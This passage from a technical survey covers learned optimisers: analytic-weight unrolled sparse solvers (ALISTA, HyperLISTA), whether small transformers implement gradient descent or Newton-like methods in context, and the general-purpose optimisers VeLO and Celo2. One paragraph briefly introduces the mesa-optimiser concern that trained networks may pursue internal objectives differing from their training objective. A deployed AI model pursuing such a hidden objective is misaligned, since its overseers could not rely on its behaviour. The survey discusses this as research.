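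These results don't prove that the computed matrix is as good as a learned one. For signals with 10 non-zero entries, the lower bound still allows the error to shrink by a factor of 59,000 or more in every layer, so a learned matrix could converge linearly and still be much faster than the computed one. Also, the upper bound applies to the matrix with the smallest overlap, not the one ALISTA computes. In the small example, ALISTA's matrix has an overlap of 0.8, which is no better than that of A itself.

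The claim in the paper's full title, that analytic weights are "as good as learned weights", therefore rests on experiments. It concerns retained performance, so it could hold even if a trained matrix looked quite different from the computed one.

### From 32 numbers to three

A 16-layer ALISTA has 32 trained numbers, which are a compromise across all the signals in the training set. *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* (Behrens, Sauder and Jung, 2020) adds an LSTM that chooses the step sizes and thresholds separately for each signal, which makes the solver more accurate but puts a hard-to-read network back into it.

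Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA*, made the same choices with formulas. They fix γ at 1 and add momentum, which is β times the last change in x. They also let the p largest entries skip the shrinking, an idea from their 2018 paper, because large entries are probably real and shrinking makes them too small. The formulas are, in slightly simplified form,

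θ = c₁ μ ‖A⁺(Ax − b)‖₁
β = c₂ μ × (number of non-zero entries in x)
p = c₃ log( ‖A⁺b‖₁ / ‖A⁺(Ax − b)‖₁ )

The matrix A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, turns the unexplained part of the measurements into an estimate of the error in the signal. The threshold therefore falls as the recovered signal improves, and more entries skip the shrinking. Only c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on training data. Chen and colleagues found them by searching a grid of values, which gave better results than gradient descent. They named the solver HyperLISTA.

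The proofs also assume that the non-zero entries have a minimum size and that the noise is small. Under these assumptions, the error after enough layers is smaller than the smallest true non-zero entry, so the solver has found exactly the right set of entries. It then only has to solve a system of linear equations, which momentum is known to speed up. If each layer multiplies the error bound by 0.9 without momentum, the factor with momentum is 0.684. Ten layers then reduce the bound to 2% of its initial value instead of 35%.

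With settings chosen for each signal, the solver can switch to conjugate gradients, a classic method for linear equations, and the error then shrinks by a larger factor at every step. However, the ideal settings in the proofs depend on x*, so HyperLISTA uses estimates that the proofs don't cover.

### What each step cost

All these experiments use 250 measurements, 500 signal entries and 16 layers, and the table gives the number of trained values for that size. The counts in the first and third rows come from formulas in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024).

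| Version | Trained numbers | Reported recovery error |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA, separate matrices in each layer | 6,000,016 | Starting point |
| One matrix per layer (2018) | 2,000,016 | Same final error as LISTA, with and without noise |
| One learned matrix for all layers (2019) | 125,032 | Comparable, with and without noise |
| ALISTA (2019) | 32 | Comparable, with and without noise |
| HyperLISTA (2021) | 3 | Lower than ALISTA's, with and without noise |

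Gregor and LeCun's original design, which shares its matrices between layers, would have 375,500 trained numbers at this size. ALISTA and HyperLISTA still multiply by a matrix with 125,000 entries, but they calculate it from the dictionary. A solver that doesn't shrink large entries has two more settings, which the researchers tuned by hand before HyperLISTA.

The noise results come from slightly different tests. The *ICLR 2019 LISTA Poster* (2019) reports comparable errors for ALISTA even with strong noise and plots a case in which the noise has a thousandth of the signal's power. In 2021, Chen and colleagues trained all solvers without noise and then tested them with noise at that same level. Both the 2018 and the 2021 papers show the errors for artificial signals only as curves, so it is hard to tell how close the "comparable" errors are.

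HyperLISTA also had the lowest error when the test signals had 15% non-zero entries instead of 10%, and when the entries were typically twice as large. The second result follows from its formulas. Without noise, doubling the signal doubles the threshold and every intermediate x but leaves β and p unchanged, so the relative error stays the same. ALISTA's thresholds are fixed, so they would be too small for the larger signal.

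HyperLISTA ran for 40 layers without retraining and kept its lead. ALISTA could not run for more layers just by reusing its last one. Learned optimisers for neural networks have a similar problem when they run for longer than they did in meta-training.

For photographs, there are exact figures. The researchers reconstructed standard test images from half as many measurements as pixels and scored the results in decibels (dB), where higher is better and 10 dB more means a tenth of the squared error:

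| Solver | Score in dB |
|---|---|
| FISTA, 16 steps | 29.87 |
| FISTA, 1,000 steps | 30.92 |
| LISTA | 30.85 |
| ALISTA | 32.24 |
| HyperLISTA | 33.46 |

Both simplified solvers keep well over 100% of LISTA's lead over 16 steps of FISTA. But LISTA was trained on only 51,200 patches in this comparison. In the 2018 paper, LISTA had about four million patches and an extra trained output layer, and it reached 34.26 dB on the same test images with the same proportion of measurements, which is better than HyperLISTA. The main benefit of having few parameters may therefore be that the solver needs little training data. Chen and colleagues caution that HyperLISTA may do badly on real images, which don't fit the sparse model well.

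### When the dictionary changes

LISTA's matrices are learned for one dictionary, and Liu and colleagues note that such networks perform worse if the dictionary changes. ALISTA separates the matrix W, which depends on the dictionary, from the step sizes and thresholds, which depend on the signals. For a new dictionary, one can calculate a new W, and the trained step sizes and thresholds may still be suitable if the signals are similar.

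Liu and colleagues also designed a version for dictionaries that drift slightly over time, as in video surveillance. A second unrolled network calculates W from the current dictionary, and training includes many randomly disturbed dictionaries. They report that this version is much more robust to small changes than LISTA networks trained on a single dictionary. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) instead takes the dictionary as an input along with the measurements. Chen and colleagues did not test HyperLISTA with a changed dictionary and list this as a limitation.

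### Extensions and an exception

Liu and colleagues extended their method to convolutional dictionaries, where small filters slide over a whole image. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels and 64 filters of 7 × 7, the table of products between columns would have about 500 billion entries. They proved that, for large images, the solution approaches that of a smaller problem in which the image is 13 pixels wide and wraps around at the edges. The table for this smaller problem has about 117 million entries.

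*Algorithm Unfolding for Block-sparse and MMV Problems with Reduced Training Overhead* (2022) extends the theorems to signals whose non-zero entries come in groups. It also solves for the matrix directly, whereas earlier work used iteration. This helps in practice because the analytic weights can be hard to compute, as the survey *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) notes. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) still describes ALISTA as an important variant that converges exponentially with fewer parameters than LISTA.

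*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) reports that ALISTA fails in that paper's setup. According to Chen and colleagues, ALISTA can converge to the true signal but not to the LASSO solution, because its steps don't follow the gradient of the LASSO's first term. Gregor and LeCun trained the original LISTA to find the LASSO solution, so the computed matrix can replace the learned one only in later versions of LISTA that have a different goal. HyperLISTA avoids the problem by calculating W so that WᵀA is symmetric, which makes its steps follow the gradient of a similar function.

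*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* keeps A itself as the matrix and learns only one step size per layer. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) notes that this can outperform standard LISTA. So learning the matrices may be unnecessary even for the original goal.

### Why this worked, and why network training is harder

The researchers knew that every training problem would have the same dictionary and that the measurements would depend linearly on the signal. They also knew the correct answer, so they could measure the solver's error directly and prove that it shrinks. When an optimiser trains a neural network, by contrast, the slope and curvature of the loss change as the weights move, and no fixed matrix describes them. Many different sets of weights give the same loss, so there is no single correct answer to measure the error against.

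LISTA's design also came from an algorithm, so every trained matrix and threshold had a counterpart in ISTA, and the researchers could ask what each one needed to be for the solver to converge. The units of an LSTM have no such counterparts. The penalty network of Lu and colleagues did have them, but the theory behind it only establishes which penalties are valid, while sparse recovery theory also indicates which matrix is good.

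The closest parallel is the linear-regression optimiser of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, which they could check against mathematically derived momentum settings. They had no derived settings to check their MNIST optimiser against.

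## Testing whether transformers have learned a known optimisation algorithm

Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. Training may turn their layers into steps of an optimisation algorithm, even though their design, unlike LISTA's, does not come from one. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on small transformers that solve regression problems. The simplest match gradient descent almost exactly, but for deeper ones several algorithms fit the evidence.

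### Learning from examples in a prompt

In in-context learning, a network learns a task from examples in its prompt. For a regression problem, the prompt contains input-output pairs followed by a query, a new input whose output the network has to predict. The predictions improve with more examples, although the network's weights stay fixed. Whatever the network learns from the examples must therefore be in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Perhaps its layers fit a small model to the examples and improve the fit step by step.

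In the AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a network that runs an optimisation algorithm a mesa-optimiser, and the training process that produced it the base optimiser. They ask when training produces mesa-optimisers and what objectives these will have, because safety properties of the base optimiser may not carry over. In the regression experiments, the internal objective would be to fit the examples in the prompt, which is harmless.

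*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan et al., 2025) describes learned optimisers and in-context learning in a common framework. A learned optimiser produces weights for a separate model. In in-context learning, one network turns the examples and the query directly into a prediction, so researchers have no separate model to inspect and have to infer the update rule from the transformer's predictions, activations or weights. The transformer is then the teacher, and a known algorithm is the proposed distilled rule.

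### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent. With one input and one output, the model to fit is y = wx, and the loss is ½Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². At w = 0 the gradient is −Σxᵢyᵢ, so a step of size η gives w = ηΣxᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a query q is then

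η (Σ xᵢyᵢ) q

An attention layer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers. Here each example is one token, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query is the token (q, 0). To update a token, the layer scores every example by its similarity to that token, multiplies each example's contribution by its score, and adds up the results. Trained matrices determine what goes into the scores and the contributions. Ordinary transformers also pass the scores through a softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, which makes the attention linear.

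Suppose the score is the product of the two inputs, xᵢq, and the contribution is ηyᵢ. The query token then receives

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢq)

This is the same prediction, with the multiplications in a different order.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and the query 3. Gradient descent computes w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 and predicts 1 × 3 = 3.0. The attention layer computes the scores 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and then 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3.0. It reaches the same answer without ever computing w. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so in their notation this step size would be 0.2.)

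The correct answer is 6, since both examples lie on the line y = 2x. A second layer gets closer. In the full construction, the first layer also subtracts the model's current prediction for each example from that example's output, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer runs the same calculation on these remainders and adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5, which matches the result of two steps of gradient descent.

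An exact solver would compute w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 10 / 5, but linear attention can only multiply and add. Gradient descent replaces the division with repeated multiplication and addition, as *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out.

### Comparing a trained layer with the formula

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on freshly generated tasks, each with ten examples of ten inputs and no noise. For comparison, they built a second layer from the formula and picked the step size that worked best on 10,000 tasks. They then ran both layers on 10,000 new tasks and made four comparisons:

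- *Loss.* The two layers had the same loss, about 0.2.
- *Predictions.* The difference between their predictions was close to zero.
- *Sensitivity.* They measured how much each prediction changes when each number in the query changes. For a linear model, these sensitivities are its weights, so they reveal the model that the layer has implicitly fitted. The two sets pointed in almost exactly the same direction.
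- *Interpolation.* After correcting the scale of the trained weights with a single factor, they averaged them with the constructed ones. The resulting layer had the same loss as the other two.

The paper plots the differences and similarities without giving exact values. Interpolation is the most demanding of these tests, because two networks can make similar predictions with different weights, and averaging such weights often ruins performance.

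The match also held under unfamiliar conditions. With larger inputs than in training, both layers got worse in the same way. Both diverged quickly when the researchers applied them repeatedly, but when the researchers multiplied every update by 0.75, both layers reduced the loss at the same rate for 50 steps. The formula thus has both high fidelity and full retained performance, a combination that few of the fitted equations in earlier sections achieved.

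The design of the layer makes this result less surprising. The best single gradient step, calculated from the distribution of tasks, removes only about half the squared error of always predicting zero, although ten noise-free examples are enough to determine ten weights exactly. A layer of linear attention is too simple to do much better. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) later proved that the layer's best possible weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, according to the summary in *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026). This method multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix so that steps can be longer in some directions than in others. In von Oswald's tasks all inputs have the same spread, so the matrix reduces to an ordinary step size. Training therefore found the best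 solution available to the layer, which is one step of gradient descent.

### Deeper networks need a modified rule

The simple formula fails for two layers. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies the same layer twice, it beat two steps of gradient descent, even with a tuned step size, and its predictions moved away from those of gradient descent as training continued. They found that the network also changes the inputs in each layer:

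x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

Here X contains the inputs of all the examples and γ is one extra number. The researchers call the combined rule GD++.

The extra step helps when the curvature is uneven. Gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, which makes it slow in the flattest direction. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number. For tasks with 25 examples, the curvatures ranged from 0.097 to 7.712, a condition number of about 80, and the γ in the trained weights was 0.099. The rule changes each curvature λ to λ(1 − γλ)². The smallest curvature hardly changes, at 0.095, but none can exceed 1.5, so the condition number falls to about 16.

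With a tuned γ and step size, GD++ matched the two-layer network almost perfectly, and interpolation worked again. Matching a network with five separate layers took a γ and a step size for each layer, ten numbers in all. The network's predictions then closely matched those of GD++, but averaging the two sets of weights raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to scale factors in different layers that can compensate for one another. The evidence for five layers therefore comes only from the network's behaviour. The match was also worse far outside the training range.

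Standard transformer components weakened the match with gradient descent further. With softmax, a single attention head (one unit that computes its own scores and contributions) could not reach the loss of gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, apparently because the errors introduced by the softmax largely cancel between them, judging by the trained weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token, also reduced performance and similarity to gradient descent.

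In most of these experiments, each token contained both an input and its output, which made the task easier. When inputs and outputs were separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent and took about ten times as long to train. The first layer seemed to copy each output next to its input. This copying needed softmax, and the researchers could not train a purely linear network to do it.

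### A rule taken from the weights

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, simplified a trained network until an algorithm remained, rather than starting with a candidate algorithm. Their linear transformers learned to fill in a missing block D of a matrix from three visible blocks, A, B and C. In a regression problem, A contains the example inputs, B their outputs, C the query and D the answer.

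They reduced the attention heads from eight per layer to one, rounded the weights to a few values and removed the small ones, checking the loss along the way. Three numbers per layer were left. The resulting rule is

A ← A − ηρ AAᵀA
B ← B − ηρ BAᵀA
C ← C − γρ AAᵀC
D ← D − γρ BAᵀC

with ρ = 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The constants are η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9 (a different γ from the one in GD++). The same rule emerged when the researchers restricted the attention to a few dimensions or divided the data among several machines.

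They also measured how closely the rule matched the network at each layer. In the unrestricted network, the average squared difference between the rule's values and the network's never exceeded 0.00053. That is about half a percent of the average squared entry in the starting matrices, which is about 0.1. The entries of A shrink in later layers, so the relative error there is larger.

Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that for single outputs their rule is the same update as GD++, but they disagree with von Oswald and colleagues about what to call it. They think the changes to A resemble the Newton–Schulz method, which inverts a matrix by repeated multiplication, and that the network can't be doing gradient descent on a parameter because it has no explicit parameter. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found preliminary signs that the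 late layers of trained transformers encode the weights of a fitted model, which is some evidence against their argument about the parameter.

Lutz and colleagues proved convergence for a more cautious rule than the one their network learned. The proof assumes η = 1/3 and γ = 1, and the rule calculates ‖A‖ for each problem. The network instead uses a fixed value, stored in its weights, that is close to the largest norm in a typical training batch. If the network used the exact norm with η = 1, the first layer would remove the strongest direction in A and later layers could not recover it.

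With the constants from the proof, the number of iterations the rule needs grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. At a condition number of 10,000, it needed about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradients. But it multiplies whole matrices, so on the 240 × 240 matrices in these tests, each iteration takes roughly 240 times as much arithmetic as one of conjugate gradients.

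### Newton's method as a rival

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deep transformers behave like Newton's method. The version they tested repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX, where each row of X is now one example:

M ← 2M − MSM
w = MXᵀy

In the earlier example, S = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 10. Starting from M = 0.1, the predictions for the query 3 are:

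| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

The first two predictions are identical for both methods, so the outputs of a two-layer network on this problem could not show which method it uses. After that, Newton's method goes through the same values faster. Its third prediction equals gradient descent's fourth, and its fourth equals gradient descent's eighth. Telling the methods apart therefore requires measuring how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer.

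Fu and colleagues tested a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 design, including softmax, trained on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They retrained the final readout separately for every layer, so that each layer produced a prediction. They then found the number of Newton or gradient steps that gave errors most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

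On problems with a condition number of 100, gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on easy problems. This is strong evidence that the transformer isn't using plain gradient descent, because a 12-layer network has too few layers to carry out 2,000 steps.

The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method (one that uses curvature), because the layers' progress also matched that of BFGS, another such method. They prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but a 12-layer network built this way would run only four. The trained network matches 21 iterations, so it must work differently.

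Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues later found, in 2024, that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly, as Fu and colleagues note. This result brings the two groups' positions closer. Both thus agree that deeper transformers correct for curvature, and they disagree mainly about whether that correction is an addition to gradient descent or a different algorithm.

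### Ridge regression and the limits of matching

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. In the one-input case its solution is

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ)

With λ = 5, ridge regression on the original examples gives w = 10 / 10 = 1 and a prediction of 3.0, the same as one gradient step. Because w is the same, the two methods agree on every query, and their predictions differ only when the examples change. If the second example is (3, 6) instead of (2, 4), the gradient step predicts 6.0 and ridge regression predicts 4.0.

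*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that ridge regression with the right λ gives the average of all plausible models if the true weights and the noise follow Gaussian distributions. No other method has a lower expected squared error, so any sufficiently large and well-trained network should approach ridge regression's predictions, whatever its layers compute. Akyürek and colleagues found this convergence in wide and deep networks. Other networks matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data.

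Ridge regression also specifies only an answer, which a network can compute in several ways. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* that transformers can carry out ridge regression in context, and according to Fu and colleagues, the constructions in that paper do so by gradient descent. The same network can therefore be doing both ridge regression and gradient descent.

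Transformers and classical algorithms can also agree on ordinary prompts despite large differences. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites 2024 work in which adversarial attacks, inputs designed to cause wrong predictions, transferred poorly between the two. If a transformer ran one of those algorithms exactly, an attack on one would work on the other. The attacks also transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random seeds, so even networks with the same design and training may work differently.

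A transformer may not have a single algorithm to identify. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the learned algorithm depends on the training distribution. The γ in GD++ is a small example of this, falling from 0.179 for tasks with 10 examples to 0.029 for tasks with 100. *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* adds that one transformer can use different procedures for different prompts. A match found on one family of prompts might therefore not hold for another.

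### Do the results apply to language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that these results carry over to language models. The small transformers were trained only on regression prompts, whereas language models train on ordinary text and develop the ability to learn from examples as a by-product. Even if some weights implement gradient descent and training on regression finds them, training on text may not. This is their most convincing argument, and experiments on regression models alone cannot answer it.

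Their argument from the weights is weaker. At the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would fill two of the matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices have far fewer. But the same computation in rotated coordinates uses matrices with hardly any zeros, so counting zeros can't rule out the computation. They also object that the construction divides the step size by the number of examples, which a fixed weight can't do when prompts vary in length. Softmax attention could supply this division, because it averages over tokens instead of adding them up.

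The order of the examples doesn't affect the result of gradient descent on a whole batch, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed considerably when Shen and colleagues reordered eight examples. The predictions were also more sensitive to order than those of Adam or of gradient descent on one example at a time. This sensitivity rules out exact batch gradient descent but not an approximation of it, since the GPT-2-style transformer of Fu and colleagues also processes examples from left to right and still closely matched a method that ignores order.

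For a direct test, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B by gradient descent on the examples that would otherwise go into the prompt, then compared its outputs with those of the original model given the examples in its prompt. Across four text classification datasets, in-context learning was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning was 36% to 49% accurate with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%, comparable to in-context learning with a few. The ten most likely next words also overlapped much less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt.

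The overlap is less informative than it looks, because most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also had little overlap, even though both were trained by gradient descent. The accuracy gap is better evidence, but mainly against the idea that a prompt works like fine-tuning the language model itself. Dai, Sun and colleagues had concluded from their own experiments on language tasks that it does.

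Von Oswald and colleagues proposed instead that the network fits a small implicit model inside its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, and again found a gap. They acknowledge that they could not search all the possible sub-models. Fine-tuning a matrix is also a poor substitute for fitting a model that exists only in activations.

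Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear regression to explain only a limited part of how language models work. They suggested that larger transformers might run gradient descent on features computed by earlier layers, and demonstrated this mechanism on sine waves. A trained transformer block that transforms the data before its attention layer made nearly the same predictions as a small network whose last layer had taken one gradient step.

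More recent work has mostly refined earlier findings on small problems. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) still concludes from earlier regression studies that, with one partial exception, the learned solver is basically gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that a deeper linear transformer corresponds to preconditioned gradient descent if certain weights are zero. Mittal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it remains unclear whether such findings extend beyond these specific set-ups.

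## What is known about large general-purpose learned optimisers

Most of the optimisers that researchers have turned into rules were small and built for one kind of problem. A few others are meant to replace Adam in ordinary training, including on problems their designers never saw. Researchers have measured how well these train networks and what resources they need, but know much less about what they compute. For one recent optimiser, a comparison suggests that the learned part adds very little to the formulas around it.

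### How VeLO computes an update

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing to meta-train VeLO, an optimiser that needs no tuning. A network's parameters are grouped into tensors, such as the weight matrix of one layer. For each tensor, an LSTM with 512 units takes as input summary statistics about the gradients, the recent trend of the loss and the fraction of training completed. For each parameter, a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units then computes the update from about 30 features, mostly running averages of that parameter's gradient.

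The LSTM sets the tiny network's weights by mixing weights from a learned collection. Two parameters with identical gradient histories can therefore get different updates if they belong to different layers. The tensors also influence each other, because each LSTM receives the largest values found across all tensors.

The meta-training problems included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. Metz and colleagues scored each run by its final training loss. Runs lasted up to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 later. Meta-training used 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators for about four weeks.

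Metz and colleagues also found that VeLO's steps grow quickly at the start of training and then shrink, and that the loss drops sharply just before the planned end. Within one network, step sizes can differ between tensors by a factor of up to a million. Janson and colleagues found that VeLO gained little from an added hand-written schedule, which fits the idea that it has a schedule of its own. Adding one to the learned optimiser that had diverged after 65,000 steps let it train stably for 150,000.

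### Where VeLO fails

VeLO beat learning-rate-tuned Adam on all 83 fairly small test problems. It also beat NAdamW on more than 85% of them, even though 1,000 NAdamW settings were tried on each problem. However, these problems resembled the ones used in meta-training, and VeLO had more difficulty with larger models.

Moudgil and colleagues put VeLO's limit on model size at 600 million parameters, while Metz and colleagues put it at about 500 million. Neither number is a sharp threshold. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO did worse than Adam on a vision transformer with 650 million parameters, but the Adam settings had been tuned by hand for more than a year. In a single run on a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable and did worse than untuned Adafactor.

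Even on a language model with just 100 million parameters, many VeLO runs diverged because the model's activations kept growing, until the researchers added weight decay. VeLO's last step may contribute, since it multiplies each update by the size of the tensor's current weights, so larger weights get larger updates. VeLO also did badly on runs longer than 200,000 steps and on a simulated robot.

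*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* independently compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings on four larger problems. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one problem, a graph network. On the image dataset ImageNet, VeLO's training loss was 0.105 and Adam's was 0.047, but VeLO had the lowest loss on held-out images.

The same test casts doubt on the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. Users must enter the planned number of steps, and the test used two values, corresponding to 100% and 75% of the time allowed. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the smaller number on an advertising dataset, and only with the larger number on the graph network.

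### Celo2: a small network inside a hand-built optimiser

Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues published in February 2026, leaves much less to learning. It computes an update for each weight matrix in these steps:

- Update the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, with fixed decay rates.
- Divide each resulting feature by its typical size across the tensor.
- Feed each parameter's features into a network with two hidden layers of eight units, which outputs one number.
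- Orthogonalise the resulting matrix, as explained below, and rescale it to a standard size.
- Multiply by a learning rate that the user tunes, and apply weight decay.

Only the third step uses learned weights, a few hundred in all. In the language models, AdamW updates the embeddings, the tables that turn words into numbers.

Celo2's 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training used four small image classification problems with 8 × 8 pixel images. Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the largest on about 13 billion tokens (word fragments). They compared it with VeLO and with AdamW, whose settings they took from earlier, larger searches and tuned further. They claim in a figure caption that Celo2 outperformed both, but more cautiously call it competitive in the text.

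On a vision transformer, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it performed about as well as AdamW and much better than VeLO. However, AdamW's best learning rate in all three games was the highest one tested, so AdamW might have done better with a higher rate.

### What the normalisation leaves to learn

Celo2 divides the network's output by its typical size, so every update to a tensor has the same overall size before the learning rate applies. The network therefore can't shrink its steps late in training or take longer steps in one layer than in another. The user's learning rate and schedule determine these differences in step size, which the optimisers of Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to learn from the gradients.

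Normalising the inputs removes more information. If all gradients become 100 times larger, the features stay practically the same, and so does the update. One can prove this without knowing the network's weights, much as with Adam.

Orthogonalisation goes further. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, and orthogonalisation sets all these stretching factors to about 1 while keeping the directions. For example, if the network outputs a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, both diagonal entries end up near 1. The result would be the same for 9 and 0.01. For a square matrix, this removes slightly more than half of the degrees of freedom in the network's output. The network still determines the directions, for example by giving more weight to recent gradients or to old ones.

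### Which parts matter

Most of the ablations use Celo2-base, a version without orthogonalisation or AdamW, on the 30-million-parameter language model. Moudgil and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each variant.

| Change to Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.812 |
| No random rescaling of the meta-training problems | 4.417 |
| Hidden layers of 4 units | 4.128 |
| Hidden layers of 16 or 32 units | 3.857 or 3.869 |
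| No output normalisation | 3.961 |
| Output normalisation only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Dividing by the accumulated size of past updates | 3.860 |
| The same, as a cap on large updates only | 3.999 |
| A fixed cap on large updates | 4.084 |
| A second output that scales each parameter's update | 3.900 |
| The same, averaged over each tensor | 4.075 |
| Decay rate of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 for squared gradients, not 0.95 | 3.922, 3.865 or 3.893 |

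The biggest effect comes from how the meta-training problems are set up, rather than from any part of the optimiser. During meta-training, the researchers multiplied each problem's initial weights by a random factor, typically between 0.001 and 1,000. Without this rescaling, the loss rose by 0.6.

Output normalisation helped only when it was present during meta-training, so the network must have learned something different because of it. Adding a second output for the length of each step made the results worse, which suggests that networks that set their own step length transfer badly to new problems. Some differences in the table are small enough to be noise.

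On the 124-million-parameter model, orthogonalisation and using AdamW for some parameters each lowered the loss further. They helped more when included in meta-training than when added afterwards.

These results also qualify the claim that Celo2 generalises from tiny images to language. The network's weights never depended on text, but Moudgil and colleagues chose settings such as the layer size and decay rate according to how well they worked on a language model.

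### Replacing the network with momentum

The most informative comparison for anyone who wants a formula is in the appendix, where Moudgil and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model with Muon and with a variant of Celo2. Muon, a hand-designed optimiser from 2024, orthogonalises ordinary momentum. The Celo2 variant differed only in using the learned network in place of momentum. The final losses were 3.35588 for the Celo2 variant and 3.35636 for Muon.

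This amounts to an ablation of the learned part, and the network changed the final loss by 0.0005. One hand-set constant, the factor of 0.2 that the variant borrows from Muon, had about 25 times as large an effect. Without it, Celo2's loss was 3.36785, worse than Muon's. However, Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, so the network may speed up training before the end.

The comparison shows that, on this problem, an explicit rule that wasn't extracted from the network can replace it with almost no loss of performance. It doesn't show that the network computes momentum, especially since orthogonalisation removes many of the differences between updates. Moudgil and colleagues report the comparison for only one model, so it is unknown whether the same holds for the 1.3-billion-parameter model or for Atari.

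### What a formula would save

Moudgil and colleagues write that Celo2-base takes the same time as Adam and that orthogonalisation makes Celo2 about 1.3 times slower. Janson and colleagues measured much larger differences for VeLO and a simpler learned optimiser. On a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, the update took 5 milliseconds with Adam, 114 with VeLO and 100 with the simpler optimiser. Computing the gradients took another 56 milliseconds, so training with VeLO took nearly three times as long as with Adam.

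The two accounts are compatible because Janson and colleagues used one GPU and small batches of 32 images, whereas Moudgil and colleagues spread their large runs over 32 TPU chips. Metz and colleagues estimate that VeLO would add only about 2% to the computation needed to train a model with 540 billion parameters on 6,144 chips.

When Janson and colleagues split the update across four GPUs, Muon's training step was 2% longer than Adam's and VeLO's was 13% longer, so a formula as fast as Muon would have cut VeLO's training time by about a tenth.

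A formula might save much less if it still needs all of the network's inputs. According to Janson and colleagues, the bottleneck is moving numbers in and out of memory, not arithmetic. Their GPU code even computes every feature twice to avoid storing it. A formula with the same inputs would have to read the same running averages, so the main saving would come from finding that some of them are unnecessary.

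Celo2 stores four running averages per parameter, and Adam stores two. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters at 32-bit precision, these averages take up about 21 GB of memory with Celo2 and 10 GB with Adam. A rule that uses only momentum would need about 5 GB.

### Recombining past gradients

Choi and colleagues published a design in October 2026 that is closer to a formula from the outset. Its update is

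Δθ = −Σ αₕ Sₕ

where each Sₕ is the average gradient over a separate stretch of the past. The first covers the latest step, the next covers the two steps before it, then four, eight and so on. Seventeen such averages cover 131,071 steps. A network with 37,389 weights chooses the coefficients αₕ, which are never negative, for groups of up to 256 parameters at a time.
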